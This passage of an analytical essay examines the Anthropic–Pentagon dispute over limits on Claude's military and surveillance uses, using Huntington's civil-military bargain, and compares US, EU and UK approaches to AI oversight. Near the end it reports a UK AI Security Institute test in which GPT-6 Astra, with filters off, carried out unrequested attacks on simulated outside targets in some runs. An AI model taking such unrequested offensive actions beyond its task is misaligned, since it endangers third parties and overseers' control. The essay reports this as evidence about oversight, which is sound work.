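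Control over a supplier also does not explain the breadth of the sanctions. The Pentagon could have ended its agreement and bought from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. It did not need to stop private companies from using Claude in their civilian business. A dispute about weapons and surveillance also did not require the president to stop the Treasury and the federal housing regulator from using Claude.

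### An expert body keeping to its limits

Anthropic presents its refusal as professional judgment. In a January 15 email, Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who might have been expected to side with the Pentagon.

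This reading is most convincing for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's staff know how Claude fails, and an expert who thinks a system is too unreliable to kill people without supervision should say so.

Anthropic's claim to expertise is weaker on surveillance. It gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main argument was that surveillance law is out of date. That may well be true, and a company is entitled to say it, but training language models gives nobody special authority over how much a government should know about its citizens. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That is a legitimate reason to refuse work, but it does not draw on expertise.

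The limits also came from one company rather than from a profession. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Employees elsewhere may have agreed with Anthropic, but no professional body had set a standard requiring their employers to refuse as well. The Pentagon could therefore replace Anthropic with a supplier that accepted its terms.

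### A government punishing disloyalty

Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. Amodei told staff in his leaked memo that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation.

Officials' words are the best evidence for this reading. Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth attacked their "arrogance", said their stance was "incompatible with American principles", and promised a transition to "a better and more patriotic service". None of these phrases describes a fault in Claude or a breach of contract. In his memo justifying the § 3252 designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

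The timing also looks bad for the government. Michael's memo is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, although he was also negotiating the contract. Officials then dealt with Anthropic in ways they usually wouldn't with a suspected saboteur. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The next month, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and press reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

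The sanctions also put far more money at stake than the contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

On the other side, the same administration had awarded Anthropic the agreement in July 2025, when the company's views on AI safety were already well known. Michael also kept negotiating after Anthropic's criticism became public, which suggests that he wanted a contract term more than a show of loyalty. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted this explanation for the § 4713 exclusion, and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the same one. Lin was unpersuaded. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling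 them a security risk, and she thought the record was consistent with officials planning to punish Anthropic publicly and then make a quiet deal.

Criticism is also not quite the same as disloyalty. Lin did not find that Anthropic would have escaped punishment by donating to the president's party, and the company might have been safe if it had refused the terms without commenting publicly. But a government that punishes criticism keeps other companies publicly silent, and that silence is at least a weak form of allegiance. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. If the government could, its contractors would have to appear loyal whatever they thought.

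The desire to control a supplier probably explains the demand for "all lawful uses" and would have explained canceling the contract. It does not explain the wider sanctions, which punishment explains better. Anthropic's appeal to expertise is sound for one of its two exceptions and doubtful for the other.

### What Huntington's bargain would have required

Under Huntington's bargain, Anthropic would have answered the technical question of whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. It would have left the government to decide the policy questions of whether to accept a given error rate in war and how much to surveil Americans.

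Under this bargain, Anthropic would therefore have explained Claude's weaknesses in private and then either accepted the Pentagon's decision or stepped aside. It did explain them politely and at length, and its offer to help with a change of supplier resembles an officer's resignation. But it broke the bargain when Amodei campaigned publicly for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while negotiating over them. An officer who did the same would have violated both the ban on public advocacy and Feaver's principle that civilians have "the right to be wrong".

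A company has no duty to behave like a military officer, and there is a good reason not to want Anthropic to. Huntington's officer carries out any lawful order, so his silence is safe only if the law is adequate. Anthropic complained that surveillance law is inadequate. If the companies that understand what AI makes possible keep quiet, legislators may learn too late that a government can lawfully do something they never meant to allow.

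The government also had obligations under the bargain. It could set the uses and replace Anthropic for declining them, but it would have had to respect the company's technical judgment, tolerate unwelcome advice, and not ask about its politics. Michael warned in his memo that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed model does not change. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. Officials made their own technical judgment and got it wrong, when they could have asked the company before designating it.

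Both sides broke the bargain. Anthropic's breach left the Pentagon looking for another supplier, while the government's breach threatened much of Anthropic's business and showed other companies that they could suffer for criticizing the government publicly.

### Applying the four questions

The table's verdict on each measure is an interpretation, and the ruling on a rehearing could change the evidence for the last verdict.

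| Measure | Whom it empowers | What it turns on | Technical judgment | Independent court | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" in all AI contracts | The Pentagon | Conduct | Stays with the company | Little need, since a company can decline | Objective |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | The presidency | Conduct | Officials could override it | Available, but the threat never became an order | Uncertain |
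| President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The president and his appointees | Largely allegiance | Not the issue | Blocked both | Subjective |
| Designation under § 3252 | The defense secretary | Largely public criticism | Officials overrode it | Struck it down | Subjective |
| Exclusion under § 4713 | The defense secretary | Disputed | Officials partly overrode it | Upheld it | Mixture |

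The "any lawful use" rule resembles objective control because civilians choose the purposes, the company builds the system, and the rule applies equally to suppliers of all political views. But it doesn't give the company a protected sphere in return or require it to be politically neutral, so it includes only part of Huntington's bargain.

The § 4713 exclusion is the hardest to classify. On the majority's account, it is close to legal oversight, since any supplier that trained such limits into a model could face the same treatment. But the defense secretary imposed it in the same week as measures that Lin found to be retaliation, and against the same company. The ruling also gives him wide power. Most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so he could probably find grounds to exclude almost any of them, and he could choose which ones by allegiance without saying so.

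Anthropic could at least go to court, where it won an injunction 17 days after suing. Litigation also led the government to narrow its claims. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm alert, records the Justice Department's assurance that defense contractors could still use Claude for other work, which contradicted Hegseth's post.

The courts' independence is harder to assess. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who ruled for his administration, and Biden appointed Lin, who ruled against it. But Henderson, who was appointed by George H. W. Bush, a Republican, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" when she heard the arguments in May. The two rulings also conflict less than they seem to, because the statutes are worded differently. The cost of suing is a more serious limit on the courts as a check. Anthropic could afford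 two lawsuits against the federal government at once, but a smaller developer might have given in on February 27.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, Anthropic's leaders signed the White House Accord alongside the president. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton already held a senior public post, which is better than appointing a friend who held no public office. But the Force's authority over the companies comes from the president and the companies' voluntary promises, rather than from a statute that would bind the next president.

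The deadlines that followed the Accord apply to all the companies that signed, so on paper they depend on what a company does. The Accord leaves technical judgment almost entirely to the companies. It sets no penalty, so courts have nothing to review.

So far the Force is closest to objective control, and it rests on one person's authority. Its membership, charter and 120-day report would show whether that is changing. The Force is more likely to outlast this president if its members are mostly officials whose posts carry legal duties than if they are his political allies. A charter that fixed its powers and required it to treat companies alike would bring it closer to legal oversight. The report could do the same by proposing standards for Congress to enact, but if it praised or blamed companies according to their support for the president, that would point toward subjective control.

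Anthropic's place in the Accord also complicates the charge of disloyalty, because an administration determined to destroy the company probably would not have invited it. But the invitation does not show that the government had returned to neutral rules, since a government that rules through personal favor could also have forgiven the company.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union relies on legal oversight. The AI Act gives its powers to the European Commission as an institution, ties penalties to conduct, and lets officials examine technical decisions. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The remaining doubt is about national allegiance. Most of the companies the Commission watches are American, and it might go easier on a European developer such as France's Mistral. Nobody can compare how the AI Office treats American and European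 companies until it has penalized someone under the Act.

Britain regulates AI more lightly. Its AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests advanced models with the developers' agreement, and no statute lets it block a release. Existing regulators apply general laws, such as those on data protection and competition, to AI companies as they do to others. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

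The Institute's power belongs to an office, it tests what models do, and it leaves companies to decide how to respond. The British approach is therefore mostly objective control, with some legal oversight from existing regulators. As with the American contract rule, the companies have not promised the political neutrality that Huntington's bargain requires in return for their freedom.

Cooperation has given the Institute good access. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, carried out unrequested attacks on simulated outside targets in 29.2 percent of runs. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the results. The Institute's decision to publish is some evidence of independence, because an institute that depended on a company's goodwill might have withheld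 such a result. But OpenAI had allowed the test, and a leader with something to hide could refuse the next one without breaking any British law.
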